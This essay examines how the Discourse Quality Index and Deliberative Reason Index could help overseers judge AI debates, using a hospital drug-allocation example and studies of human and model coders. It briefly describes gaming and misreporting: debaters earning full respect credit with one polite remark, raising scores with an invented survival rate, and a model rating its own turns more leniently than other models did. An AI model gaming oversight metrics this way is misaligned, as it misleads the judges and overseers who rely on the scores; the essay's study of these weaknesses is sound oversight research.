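An overseer who cannot judge whether the verdict is right can still check whether Alice and Bob gave reasons, answered each other and treated the other side fairly. Political scientists often do this with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme that scores speeches for justification, respect and related qualities. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues designed it for parliamentary debates (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003), and other researchers have since adapted it for citizens' forums, online chat and language models.

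### From discourse ethics to a coding sheet

The DQI comes from Habermas's discourse ethics, a theory of how people can justify norms to each other. The theory's central principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad ones. The hospital's rule for allocating its ten courses of the drug would have to be acceptable to all forty patients, including the thirty who would get none. Nobody can make a rule acceptable to everyone by giving orders, so people have to argue about it.

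Habermas and his followers set conditions for such an argument. Anyone may join in and raise any claim. Speakers give reasons, consider the common good, respect each other, mean what they say and at least try to reach agreement. Steenbergen and colleagues turned every condition into a score except sincerity, which they left out because a coder cannot see what a speaker believes.

Coders score one speech at a time, and an interruption counts as a speech. Within each speech they score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. If a judge asks Alice how many patients have kidney failure and she simply answers, her answer gets no score. That leaves out a good deal of what helps a judge in an AI debate. The rest falls under seven categories:

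| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disrupts the speaker; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to the interests of a particular group; 1: neutral; 2a: appeal to the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: appeal to helping the least advantaged |
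| Respect toward groups that the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neither negative nor positive remarks; 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect toward others' demands | the same three codes |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them; 1: mentions but disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: finds value in them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker holds a fixed position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to some other debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits this one |

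A speech can receive the content codes 0, 2a and 2b together, because speakers often appeal to a group's interests and to the common good at once.

### Scoring the hospital debate

Suppose Alice opens by saying, "The hospital should treat the ten patients with the best chances. That saves about six people, while a lottery saves three or four, and a hospital is there to save as many people as it can."

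Bob replies that the hospital should draw lots. "The hospital's survival scores are lower for people with chronic illness, who are more often poor, so ranking patients by score puts the worst-off last. They deserve the same care as anyone else. Alice's six lives are a bookkeeper's answer."

Alice then says that Bob has raised an important point. "The hospital should take chronic illness out of the scores and then rank the patients. That still saves more people than a lottery, which is what a hospital is for. It also stops poorer patients losing their place because they were already ill, which would be unfair."

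Nobody interrupts, so all three speeches get 1 for participation. Alice's opening gets 2 for justification, because she gives a reason (more lives) and says why it supports her demand (saving lives is what a hospital is for). If she left out the hospital's purpose, some coders would give her 1, but others would still give her 2, since the rules let them count an unstated link when its meaning is beyond reasonable doubt. Bob also gets 2, for one complete justification. Alice's reply gets 3 because it gives two.

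On content, Alice's opening scores 2a because it appeals to the greatest number. Bob scores both 0 and 2b because he speaks for a particular group that is also the least advantaged. Alice's reply mentions the same group and appeals to both versions of the common good, the greatest number and the least advantaged. On respect toward groups, Bob scores 2 because he says the poorer patients deserve equal care, while Alice is neutral about them.

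Bob's remark about bookkeeping lowers his scores for the other two kinds of respect. He gets 0 for how he treats Alice's demand and 1 for how he treats her argument, which he mentions only to sneer at. Alice's reply gets 3 for counterarguments because she calls Bob's point important. It probably also gets 2 for constructive politics, since she changes the ranking to meet his concern. A stricter coder could give her 0 on the grounds that she has only improved her own proposal.

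| Category | Alice's opening | Bob | Alice's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (0–1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification (0–3) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 2a | 0, 2b | 0, 2a, 2b |
| Respect toward groups (0–2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Respect toward demands (0–2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Respect toward counterarguments (0–3) | none yet | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics (0–2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

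Researchers can choose which categories to add together. In their example, Steenbergen and colleagues added the level of justification, respect toward groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good, for a maximum of six. On that sum, Alice's opening scores 4, while Bob's speech and Alice's reply both score 5. Bob loses no points for his sneer, and his kind words about poorer patients raise his score to match that of Alice's reply. If the sum also includes respect toward counterarguments, Alice's reply scores 8 and Bob's speech scores 6. An overseer comparing two debaters would therefore have to choose the formula before reading the debate.

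### How well the first coders agreed

Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998. Two of the index's designers, Steiner and Steenbergen, separately coded the 56 speeches that contained a demand. They agreed on 461 of 504 decisions, or 91.5%.

That figure overstates agreement because in 168 of the decisions, every speech received the same code: no speaker complained of an interruption, all of them mentioned the interests of some group, and nobody offered a compromise. Without those decisions, agreement falls to 87%.

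Coders can also agree by luck, especially when one code is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each handed out codes at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For counterarguments, Steiner and Steenbergen agreed on 89% of speeches. But most speeches had no counterargument to score, and the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 76%. Kappa is therefore (0.893 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757), or 0.56. For the level of justification they agreed on only 73% of speeches, but chance would have produced about 30%, so kappa is slightly higher at 0.62.

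Agreement between the two scorers, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for respect toward groups and 0.84 for respect toward demands. These are good results, since a common rule of thumb treats values above 0.60 as at least substantial agreement. But they come from one debate, and the two scorers had written the rules themselves. Other people using the same rules would probably agree less.

### A version for ordinary citizens

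In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) revised the index to score ordinary citizens rather than members of parliament. EuroPolis brought 348 randomly chosen Europeans to Brussels in 2009 to discuss migration and climate change. The researchers coded 944 speeches about migration from thirteen of its small groups.

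Their six categories leave out participation and constructive politics and add questioning and story-telling. They included story-telling because many theorists now accept personal stories as a proper part of deliberation, and some argue that formal argument favours men and the privileged. An AI debater has no personal experience, so any story it told about itself would be made up.

The revision also reverses the order of two codes. In the original, a speaker who disparages a counterargument scores above one who ignores it. Gerber and colleagues put disparagement at the bottom, so Bob's sneer would drop from 1 to 0, and he would have scored higher by ignoring Alice's argument. Their order makes sense for citizens who have to spend a weekend together, but the original seems better for an AI debate, because the judge can't tell from Bob's silence whether he has an answer.

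Averaging over speeches would also penalise people for not repeating themselves, since nobody restates every reason each time they speak. Gerber and colleagues therefore took each participant's best performance in each category and asked whether it reached a high standard at least once. They then analysed the results in the way psychologists analyse intelligence tests:

logit *P*(person *i* reaches standard *j*) = *γⱼ*(*βᵢ* − *αⱼ*).

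Here *βᵢ* is the person's deliberative ability, *αⱼ* is the difficulty of the standard, and *γⱼ* is how sharply the standard separates more able people from less able ones. When *γⱼ* is 1 and a person's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance of success is about 73%. The model allows standards to differ in difficulty, and researchers can use it to test whether they all reflect a single ability. Some participants reached all the standards of classic deliberation.

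Scoring speakers only on their best performance is generous to citizens but would be dangerous with AI debaters. A debater could make one gracious remark in its opening, sneer for the rest of the debate and still get full credit for respect.

### Scoring by machine

Coding by hand is slow, and developers who train a model through debate need scores for thousands of transcripts. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, automated the work for online comments. They trained twenty small add-ons to a language model on about 13,000 German comments from news outlets' Facebook pages, which trained coders had already scored. Each add-on predicts a score from 0 to 3 for one feature of a comment, such as justification, sarcasm or whether it proposes a solution. AQuA then adds the predictions together:

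*s*(*x*) = Σ *wₖfₖ*(*x*),

where *fₖ*(*x*) is the predicted score of comment *x* on feature *k* and *wₖ* is the weight of that feature. A last step rescales the total.

Each weight is the correlation, across 1,742 comments, between the trained coders' scores and the majority view of nine crowd workers on whether the comment enriched the discussion. Proposing a solution has the largest weight (0.40), followed by justification (0.29), while sarcasm has a negative weight (−0.15).

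Some of the other weights are odd for a measure of deliberation. Respect has a weight of 0.007, so even the most respectful comment gains only about 0.02 points, while the best-justified one gains 0.87. Referring to the content of other people's comments has a slightly negative weight. This may accurately reflect what people like to read below a news story, but AI debate depends on debaters answering each other, and AQuA would lower their scores for doing so. The "fact" feature records only whether a comment makes a factual claim, so Alice would raise her score even by inventing a survival rate.

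In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), discussions among language models scored close to a human group's on AQuA. But many researchers now skip the special training and give a general-purpose model the coding instructions. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes an early attempt, in which GPT-4 rated statements from video discussions on criteria such as whether they gave a justification or added something new.

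In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 to score online chats within 391 groups of three Americans. Some participants had first talked through their own views with a chatbot that asked questions and did not argue. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video.

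The Computational Discourse Quality Index, or C-DQI, goes further and lets models write the coding rules as well. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, cut each transcript into *n* segments of up to 1,500 words, and a model scored every segment on each of *m* categories. The index is the average of all the scores:

C-DQI = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *yᵢⱼ*,

where *yᵢⱼ* is the score of segment *i* on category *j*. When they used the original DQI categories, they stretched each scale to run from 1 to 4. If Bob's speech were a segment of its own, his seven scores would become 4, 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.7. Alice's reply would get 3.6. In practice the whole exchange would fit inside one segment, so the model would give Alice and Bob a joint score for justification. That may suit someone comparing committee meetings, but it can't show which debater argued better.

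Shizgal and colleagues compared the original categories with new codebooks that Google's Gemini models wrote from academic papers, from ten transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committees, or from both. Six models then used every codebook to score 100 other committee meetings. Their scores agreed most when they used codebooks written from transcripts. Those codebooks include categories such as procedural decorum (whether people wait their turn and avoid shouting), which models can easily recognise. In an AI debate, the software enforces the turns, so decorum would be perfect and scoring it would give the overseer no information.

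To check the scores, the researchers had another model rate every run of three turns as good or bad deliberation. Scores from all the codebooks correlated about equally with those ratings, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.66. The rating model had agreed with human annotators on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had already discarded the exchanges on which the annotators disagreed with each other. The result shows that the scores follow a general impression of quality in fairly clear cases.

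### Do people and models give the same scores?

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol play groups of six Korean citizens discussing public policy. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the 630 turns on parts of the DQI and on reciprocity, which means responding to a specific earlier point. GPT-6 Sol gave its own turns an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two models gave them an average of 1.95.

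GPT-6 Sol's higher scores may reflect a bias towards its own work or leniency towards everyone's. The models scored only GPT-6 Sol's discussions, so the results can't show which. In either case, a developer should not let a debater mark its own arguments. Two of the researchers also scored 105 of the turns, and their average justification scores were 1.36 and 2.39, a wider gap than the one between the models.

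The two outside models agreed well on reciprocity (weighted kappa 0.71) and respect (0.66), but much less on justification (0.27). Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so scores of 2 and 3 lower it less than scores of 0 and 3.

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found much better agreement. Liu and a second trained coder scored 200 excerpts from House of Commons debates on public safety, and a panel of four models scored the same excerpts. The panel agreed with Liu about as well as the second coder did.

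| Study | Coders | Statistic | Justification | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | two people, parliament | kappa | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Liu | two people, parliament | Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Liu | four-model panel and one person, parliament | Gwet's AC1 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | one model and people, online chat | intraclass correlation | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Jang and colleagues | two people, AI discussion | weighted kappa | 0.19 | 0.64 |
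| Jang and colleagues | two models, AI discussion | weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Shizgal and colleagues | six models, committees | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.08 | 0.60 |

All these statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they are not interchangeable. Gwet's AC1 makes a smaller correction for chance agreement when one code is much more common than the others, so it tends to be higher than kappa. "Respect" in the table means respect toward groups, except for Jang and colleagues, who combined all three kinds of respect.

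The figure for respect in online chat was only 0.04, even though the model and the human coders gave exactly the same code to 73% of the messages. Probably nearly all the messages were neutral about the groups concerned, so the model and the coders could agree on most of them without agreeing on which ones stood out. A similar lack of variation may lower the figures for justification in AI discussions, because language models nearly always give a reason and the coders are left to choose between codes 2 and 3.

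Even so, the low agreement on justification is worrying, because that category is closest to what an overseer wants to know. The two people who read AI-written arguments agreed on it barely more than chance would predict. The cause may be the rule about unstated links, since one reader can see a complete argument where another sees a gap, and fluent prose makes gaps easy to miss.

Random errors matter less when researchers compare averages. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model and the human coders gave a message exactly the same total only 15% of the time, but their totals correlated at 0.70, which is good enough to compare hundreds of groups. An overseer could similarly compare averages across hundreds of debates, but could not put much weight on the score of a single debate about ten courses of a drug. Averaging would also not remove a bias that all the coders shared.

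### Does the index suit a contest?

Habermas had in mind people who say what they believe, whereas AI debaters usually argue for answers that experimenters assign them. Coders can still score these debaters with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) because it doesn't measure sincerity. But researchers learn less from a debater's high score than from a citizen's, since the debater may be giving excellent reasons for an answer it would not have chosen.

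Constructive politics is the category that fits worst. Offering a compromise helps the opponent, so training would discourage debaters from doing it. Adversarial parliaments have the same problem. All 56 speeches in the Commons debate scored 0, which is partly why Liu left the category out. An overseer could leave it out too, but the missing compromises may matter. The best policy for the hospital might be a lottery among patients above some minimum chance of survival, but the judge may never hear of it if neither debater gains by suggesting it. Scores of 0 would accurately describe that weakness in the format, even though neither debater has done anything wrong.

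A speaker can score well for respect without being persuadable. Alice's reply keeps to her side and still gets full marks for its treatment of Bob's argument. In some of their discussions, Jang and colleagues held the agents to a side, either with a one-line reminder or by making them argue for it first. None of these agents changed sides, and their groups averaged between 1.93 and 1.98 out of 2 for respect. Agents who were free to change sides averaged 1.25, although 47% of them did so. However, none of the agents were competing for a judge's verdict, and a language model can easily write "that's a fair point."

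The more serious problem is that the index can score a courteous reply above one that addresses the point. In the Commons debate, a Conservative member raised a concern about funding pensions equally for men and women. The minister, Harriet Harman, replied that the member "raises an important issue, about which the pensions review is liaising with actuaries". That earned the top score of 3 for respect toward counterarguments, though Harman did not say whether the concern was justified. Suppose Alice gives a false survival rate and Bob says, "That figure is wrong, and the hospital's own records show it." A coder could easily read this as a negative remark and give him 1. Bob's reply is far more useful to the judge than Harman's, and the case for AI debate depends on debaters making replies like his.

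Liu's version of the category avoids this by measuring whether a speaker engages with the opposing reasons. Silence scores 0, a mention without a real reply scores 1, and a reply to the substance scores 2. Bob would get 2 and Harman probably 1. This measure suits AI debate better, but it seems harder to apply consistently. Agreement between Liu's two human coders was only 0.48, the lowest of their three categories, and the models did no better.

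The content category has a different fault. Its scores favor some moral views over others. Suppose a debater argues that the hospital has a special duty to patients it has treated for years. That appeal to a particular group's interests scores 0, below an appeal to society as a whole. Gerber and colleagues ranked concern for one's country below concern for the European Union, and both below concern for the world. Many people think special duties are real and sometimes come first. Scoring them lower partly settles the value question before the judge has heard the debate, so an overseer would do better to drop the category, as Liu did.

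### False arguments with good form

Alice's reply would keep all its DQI scores even if her claim that doctors can take chronic illness out of the survival scores were false and she had made it up. It would still contain two complete justifications, appeal to the common good and treat Bob with respect. The version of the DQI instructions that Shizgal and colleagues gave their models says that coders do not judge whether an argument is true or persuasive.

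A manipulative speech can rate just as highly. If Bob dwells on one frightened patient with a poor score and adds that a fair system would give her a chance, he can get 2 for justification and 2 for respect toward groups.

Defenders of the index reply that its designers built it to measure procedure, not truth. Gerber and colleagues argue that Habermas's ideal of discussion has no content of its own, so coders have no outside standard for what makes a reason good. If coders marked down reasons they found weak, a coder who disliked lotteries would mark Bob down. Coders who score only the structure of an argument can still recognise that a speaker has laid out a position fully enough for others to criticise it. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists want more attention to substance, and suggest that coders keep notes on it alongside the scores. They treat whether better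 discussion produces better decisions as a question for research. Gerber and colleagues found that EuroPolis participants changed their opinions more often when speakers justified their positions, but a false argument can change opinions too.

This defence is convincing about values but much less so about facts. A coder who ruled that equal chances matter more than lives saved would be deciding the debate, but a coder could check whether doctors can adjust the scores without deciding it. An overseer could therefore check the facts separately and leave the DQI as it is.

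The defence also relies on somebody challenging the flaws that a complete argument exposes. In a citizens' forum, a dozen people and a panel of experts might notice that Alice's adjustment is impossible, whereas in an AI debate it is mainly up to Bob to notice. Because Alice stated her claim in full, he knows exactly what to attack, but this protects the judge only if he also knows how the survival scores work.

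## How do researchers measure the reasoning behind a group's conclusions?

DQI scores can show an overseer how well Alice and Bob argued, but not how their arguments affected the people who heard them. For the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), researchers ignore the speeches and survey the participants before and after they deliberate. The index quantifies the idea of meta-consensus by measuring how closely people's agreement with each other on the considerations matches their agreement on what to do.

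### From a survey to a score

The survey has two parts. In the first, participants rate 20 to 40 statements on a scale from "most disagree" to "most agree". Researchers take the statements from public debate about the issue and include a mix of values, beliefs and facts. A survey about the hospital's ten courses of the drug might include "The survival scores are accurate enough to rank patients" and "Every patient has the same claim to a chance". In the second part, participants rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten.

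Researchers then take every possible pair of participants and calculate two Spearman correlations, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. A Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two people put things. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For two rankings of *m* options without ties, it is

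*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks that an option receives.

If a pair's two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent, whether the two people agree or not. The gap between the correlations shows how inconsistent they are. The DRI averages the gaps over all the pairs:

DRI = 1 − 2 × mean |*c* − *p*|,

where *c* is a pair's correlation on the considerations and *p* is its correlation on the options. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve people make 66.

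Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, plot each pair of participants on a graph, with agreement on considerations on the horizontal axis and agreement on options on the vertical axis. Consistent pairs, who agree as much on considerations as on options, lie on the diagonal. Pairs below it see the issue alike but want different things, and pairs above it want similar things for different reasons.

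### Three judges

Suppose Carol, Dan and Eve are going to judge the debate between Alice and Bob. Before it starts, they rank five options:

| Option | Carol | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the ten patients with the best survival scores | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Do the same after taking chronic illness out of the scores | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Draw lots among patients above a minimum chance of survival | 3 | 2 | 1 |
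| Draw lots among all forty | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Treat the sickest first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Carol's and Dan's ranks differ by 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 20, so the correlation between their ranks is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The same formula gives 0.7 for Carol and Eve and 0.3 for Dan and Eve.

Their ratings of the statements show a different pattern. Carol and Dan mostly agree (0.6), Carol and Eve agree a little (0.2), and Dan and Eve mostly disagree (−0.4). For simplicity, suppose the debate doesn't change these ratings, but all three judges change their minds about the options.

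| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap | Options after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol and Dan | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Carol and Eve | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dan and Eve | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.6 | | 0.1 |

The DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 before the debate and 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 after it.

The judges agree less about the options than they did before the debate. Their average correlation on the options has fallen from 0.33 to 0.17, and Dan and Eve, who agreed slightly beforehand, now disagree. The score rose because the judges' disagreement about what to do now matches their disagreement about the issue. The index is meant to detect mismatches like the one before the debate, when Dan shared most of Carol's views on the considerations but ranked her favourite policy fourth.

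Researchers can also score one member of a group by averaging only the pairs that include that person. Before the debate, Carol scores −0.1, Eve −0.2 and Dan −0.3. Dan scores lowest because his answers fit the others' worst, which does not mean that he reasons badly by himself.

### How low can the score go?

The DRI has a maximum of 1, but its formula allows scores as low as −3, not −1 as Niemeyer and Veri and *The Deliberative Deficit* state. Each correlation in the formula can be anything from −1 to 1, so the gap between two of them can be as large as 2. If two people agree about every consideration but rank the options in exactly opposite orders, their score is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3.

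The mistake seems to come from how Niemeyer and Veri scale the index. They measure each pair's distance from the diagonal, which is the gap divided by √2, and compare the average with a maximum that approaches √2/2 in large groups. That maximum corresponds to an average gap of 1, but the average gap in a small group can be larger. If three people agree on all the considerations and one reverses the others' ranking, the gaps are 0, 2 and 2, and the DRI is −1.67. If twelve people split six against six in the same way, the DRI is −1.18, and it approaches −1 as the group grows.

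This hardly matters for citizens' forums, whose scores nearly always lie between 0 and 1. But a panel judging an AI debate might well have only three members, and an overseer who assumed that the lowest possible score was −1 would misread the panel's score.

### Nineteen forums

The main evidence that deliberation raises the DRI comes from Niemeyer and colleagues, who analysed 19 forums in Western countries, 17 made up of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The score rose in 16 forums, and 11 of those rises were significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test. Across individual participants, deliberation was associated with an average rise of 0.113.

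| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track, Australia | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.56 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 | +0.19 |
| Uppsala, group building and mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 | +0.24 |
| Uppsala, control group | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Genome editing jury, Australia | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| Genome editing, control group | 0.43 | 0.45 | +0.02 |
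| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.13 |

The largest rise came from a jury of twelve citizens in Far North Queensland, who had to decide what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The five options ranged from laying bitumen to closing the road and letting the forest recover. The survey included statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree".

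Before they met, the jurors already agreed on much, including the importance of protecting the rainforest and the reefs below it, but they disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the disagreement on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had drawn attention to a few emotive points. During four days of deliberation, the jurors changed their ratings of the considerations relatively little, except on points that had been subject to misinformation. But their rankings of the options changed a great deal. At first they leaned towards upgrading the road, and by the end a strong majority wanted to close it. Measuring only their ratings of the considerations would have missed most of this change.

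The Uppsala study is less dramatic but better designed, because it had a control group of 20 people who took the same survey at the same two times without deliberating. Both deliberating groups improved, while the control group's score fell by 0.12. Niemeyer and Veri do not count that fall as significant, but it is slightly larger than the average gain from deliberation. A rise of 0.1 in a single group is therefore weak evidence that its deliberation achieved anything.

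Another weakness is that the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. It covers 52 of 152 in the Citizens' Parliament and 41 of 165 in a forum about a bridge in Fremantle. People who complete two long surveys may well be more attentive than those who don't.

### What seemed to help

Niemeyer and colleagues also asked why some forums gained more than others. The clearest explanation was group building, which they graded in five levels. At the lowest level, participants barely introduced themselves. At the third, an organiser briefed them on the norms of deliberation. At the fourth, they worked out their own rules, and at the fifth they also had mindfulness training. Going by the published scores, the eleven forums at the top two levels gained 0.20 on average, and the other eight gained 0.06. Without the Bloomfield Track, the average for the top two levels is still 0.17.

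The researchers expected longer forums to do better but found no such effect. None of these forums lasted more than four days, so the result is little evidence about assemblies that meet over several months.

Niemeyer and colleagues graded the complexity of each issue from 1 to 4, based on its breadth, technical difficulty and geographical scale. Complexity had no clear effect on the DRI by itself, but it mattered in combination with group building. In their model, for forums that directly advised decision-makers, each extra level of complexity lowers the DRI by about 0.24 if group building is minimal, but by only about 0.06 if participants write their own rules.

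In the model, people deliberate better on simple issues when their decision will count, but worse on complex ones. Organisers often assume that it helps in both cases. Niemeyer and colleagues think participants close to power start to act strategically. They cite the 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, whose members came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on the referendum.

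These findings about combinations are fragile because the model estimates six effects of forum design and issue from only 16 forums, and organisers did not assign the designs at random. Whether they apply to AI debate is even less certain, since Alice and Bob are opponents and nobody asks them to agree on rules of discussion. The judges could agree on such rules, however, if they discuss the case with each other.

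### Was it the reasoning?

The score might rise for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, and Niemeyer and colleagues try to rule out several of them.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the DRI, because people who give in to the group would change what they want without changing how they see the issue, making the two less consistent. But this holds only for pairs who already agree about the options at least as much as they agree about the considerations. Carol and Dan started with a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.0 on options. If Dan had copied part of Carol's ranking of the options to avoid an argument, the gap between the two correlations would have shrunk exactly as if he had thought it through. Niemeyer and colleagues report that many of their forums started with more agreement on considerations than on options. The Bloomfield Track jury was the most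 extreme case and had the largest rise in DRI, so their argument is weakest there.

They also reply that participants fill in the surveys privately, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. This addresses people who only pretend to agree, but not people who come to believe something because everyone around them does. Their better reply is that in Uppsala, pairs who continued to disagree about both the considerations and the options also moved closer to the diagonal, which pressure to agree would not produce. An overseer could make the same check by calculating the DRI separately for the pairs who still disagree at the end.

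Niemeyer and colleagues concede that learning facts can raise the DRI and that this effect is hard to separate from that of discussion, though they find that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect. That difficulty may not matter much in a citizens' forum, since the organisers want people to learn. It matters more for an overseer who wants to know whether the debate was worth running. If judges who read a two-page summary of the survival data improve as much as judges who hear Alice and Bob, the hospital does not need to run a debate.

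Participants might also absorb a way of seeing the issue from the experts who brief them. Niemeyer and colleagues think this unlikely when a forum hears from several sides, because a single framing would have to be comprehensive and very persuasive for participants to adopt it. They found no sign of it in their data, and add that there is nothing wrong with adopting an expert's framework after reflection. This defence is weaker for AI debate, because the two debaters supply nearly all the arguments the judges hear and may be copies of one model. If Alice and Bob both treat the hospital's problem as a choice between lives and equal chances, all three judges may do the same, which could raise their DRI even if they never think about promises the hospital has made.

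### Consistent and wrong

The index compares people with each other and doesn't measure whether each person's preferences make sense given their own beliefs. Suppose a badly printed form leads Carol, Dan and Eve to number the options backwards, so each puts their favourite last. Two reversed lists agree exactly as much as the originals did, so every correlation between their rankings stays the same and their DRI is still 0.8.

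Any group whose members give identical answers gets a perfect score of 1, even if they all make the same mistake. For example, the members could all think that the hospital should save as many lives as possible, yet all give their top ranking to the policy that saves the fewest.

Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index this way because they want a measure that involves no outside judgement about the content of a decision. They rely on integration to exclude views that are coherent only because they leave things out. It is reasonable to hope that good deliberation will do this, but the formula contains no term for integration, so the index can't distinguish a group that weighed thirty considerations from one that weighed three and agreed on the rest without thinking.

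*The Deliberative Deficit* makes the related criticism that a high score may come from people with different views who have worked out how those views relate, or from people who were alike from the start. The paper therefore adds a separate measure of diversity, the average distance between participants' survey answers. This measure is particularly useful for panels of language models, whose answers tend to start out much closer together than people's.

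The index also doesn't account for power. Niemeyer and colleagues say that a group's DRI should fall if confident or high-status members dominate it, but this argument has the same flaw as the one about conformity. Power can also affect the score when participants leave. In one of their cases, a forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants began to act strategically when decision-makers were present, and left when they saw that their views would not prevail. The group's DRI then improved. Niemeyer and colleagues say the people who left were not deliberating in good faith, which may be correct, but the score would also rise if a group drove out a minority whose reasons it had failed to understand.

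### The choice of statements

Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge that a DRI score depends on which statements the survey includes. Vague statements that nearly everyone can accept may produce a high score before anyone has deliberated. Irrelevant statements, or the omission of crucial ones, can make the score too low. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) also stresses that the lists of considerations and options must both be complete, or the survey will miss what some participants think.

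Suppose Eve bases her ranking of the options on a belief that the hospital has a special duty to patients it has treated for years. If no statement mentions that duty, her ratings may match Carol's while her ranking differs. The index would count this as inconsistency, even though her reasoning is clear. Repeating a topic across statements also affects the index. If ten of thirty statements are about survival rates, views on survival will dominate the correlations.

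This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between groups. Niemeyer and Veri report that 43 climate sceptics scored 0.39 before deliberating and 59 non-sceptics scored 0.59, and conclude that the sceptics reasoned less well together. But the difference could also arise if the survey covered the sceptics' reasons less fully. Niemeyer and Veri recommend pilot tests to check a survey's coverage, and warn against comparing raw scores from different surveys. Measuring one group twice with the same survey avoids part of the problem, because the survey's flaws are the same both times.

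### What random answers score

The most detailed published criticism of the formula comes from Veri (2026), who helped devise it. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* points out that the index treats two correlations near zero as a sign of consistency. If Carol's answers are unrelated to Dan's on both parts of the survey, the gap between the two correlations is small, so the pair raises the group's score. The same would happen if both had answered at random.

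Veri simulated 120,000 sets of survey data with varying amounts of randomness. When the answers were completely random, groups of 30 scored 0.39 on average and groups of 100 scored 0.68, which could easily be mistaken for good deliberation. He proposes giving less credit to cases where both correlations are smaller than 0.2. With that change, groups with completely random answers scored 0.13 when they had 30 members and −0.09 when they had 100.

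These figures do not apply directly to the usual index, which compares pairs of people. Veri's simulation instead splits each group in half and tests whether statements and options go together in the same way in both halves. When pairs are compared, the score from random answers depends mainly on the length of the lists and hardly at all on the size of the group. With thirty statements, that score is about 0.1 for five options and about 0.4 for ten, because correlations between longer random lists stay closer to zero. An overseer who added five options to the hospital survey could therefore raise the score of three inattentive judges by about 0.3.

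Real deliberators do not answer at random, and Veri found that his correction made little difference to the scores of five Swiss forums. In Winterthur, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.54 under the original formula and to 0.52 under the corrected one. The correction made the biggest difference in a forum on health costs, where it lowered the starting score from 0.26 to 0.17. So the problem probably does not overturn the results from citizens' forums. It is more serious for tired crowd workers or language models, whose answers may not reflect stable views.

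### From one judge to a panel

A single judge has no DRI, because the score is calculated from pairs of people, and even the individual version compares a person with the rest of a group. An overseer could instead compare Carol's answers before and after the debate. If her ratings barely changed but her ranking reversed, something other than the considerations on the survey probably changed her mind. This would be a different measure and would need its own testing.

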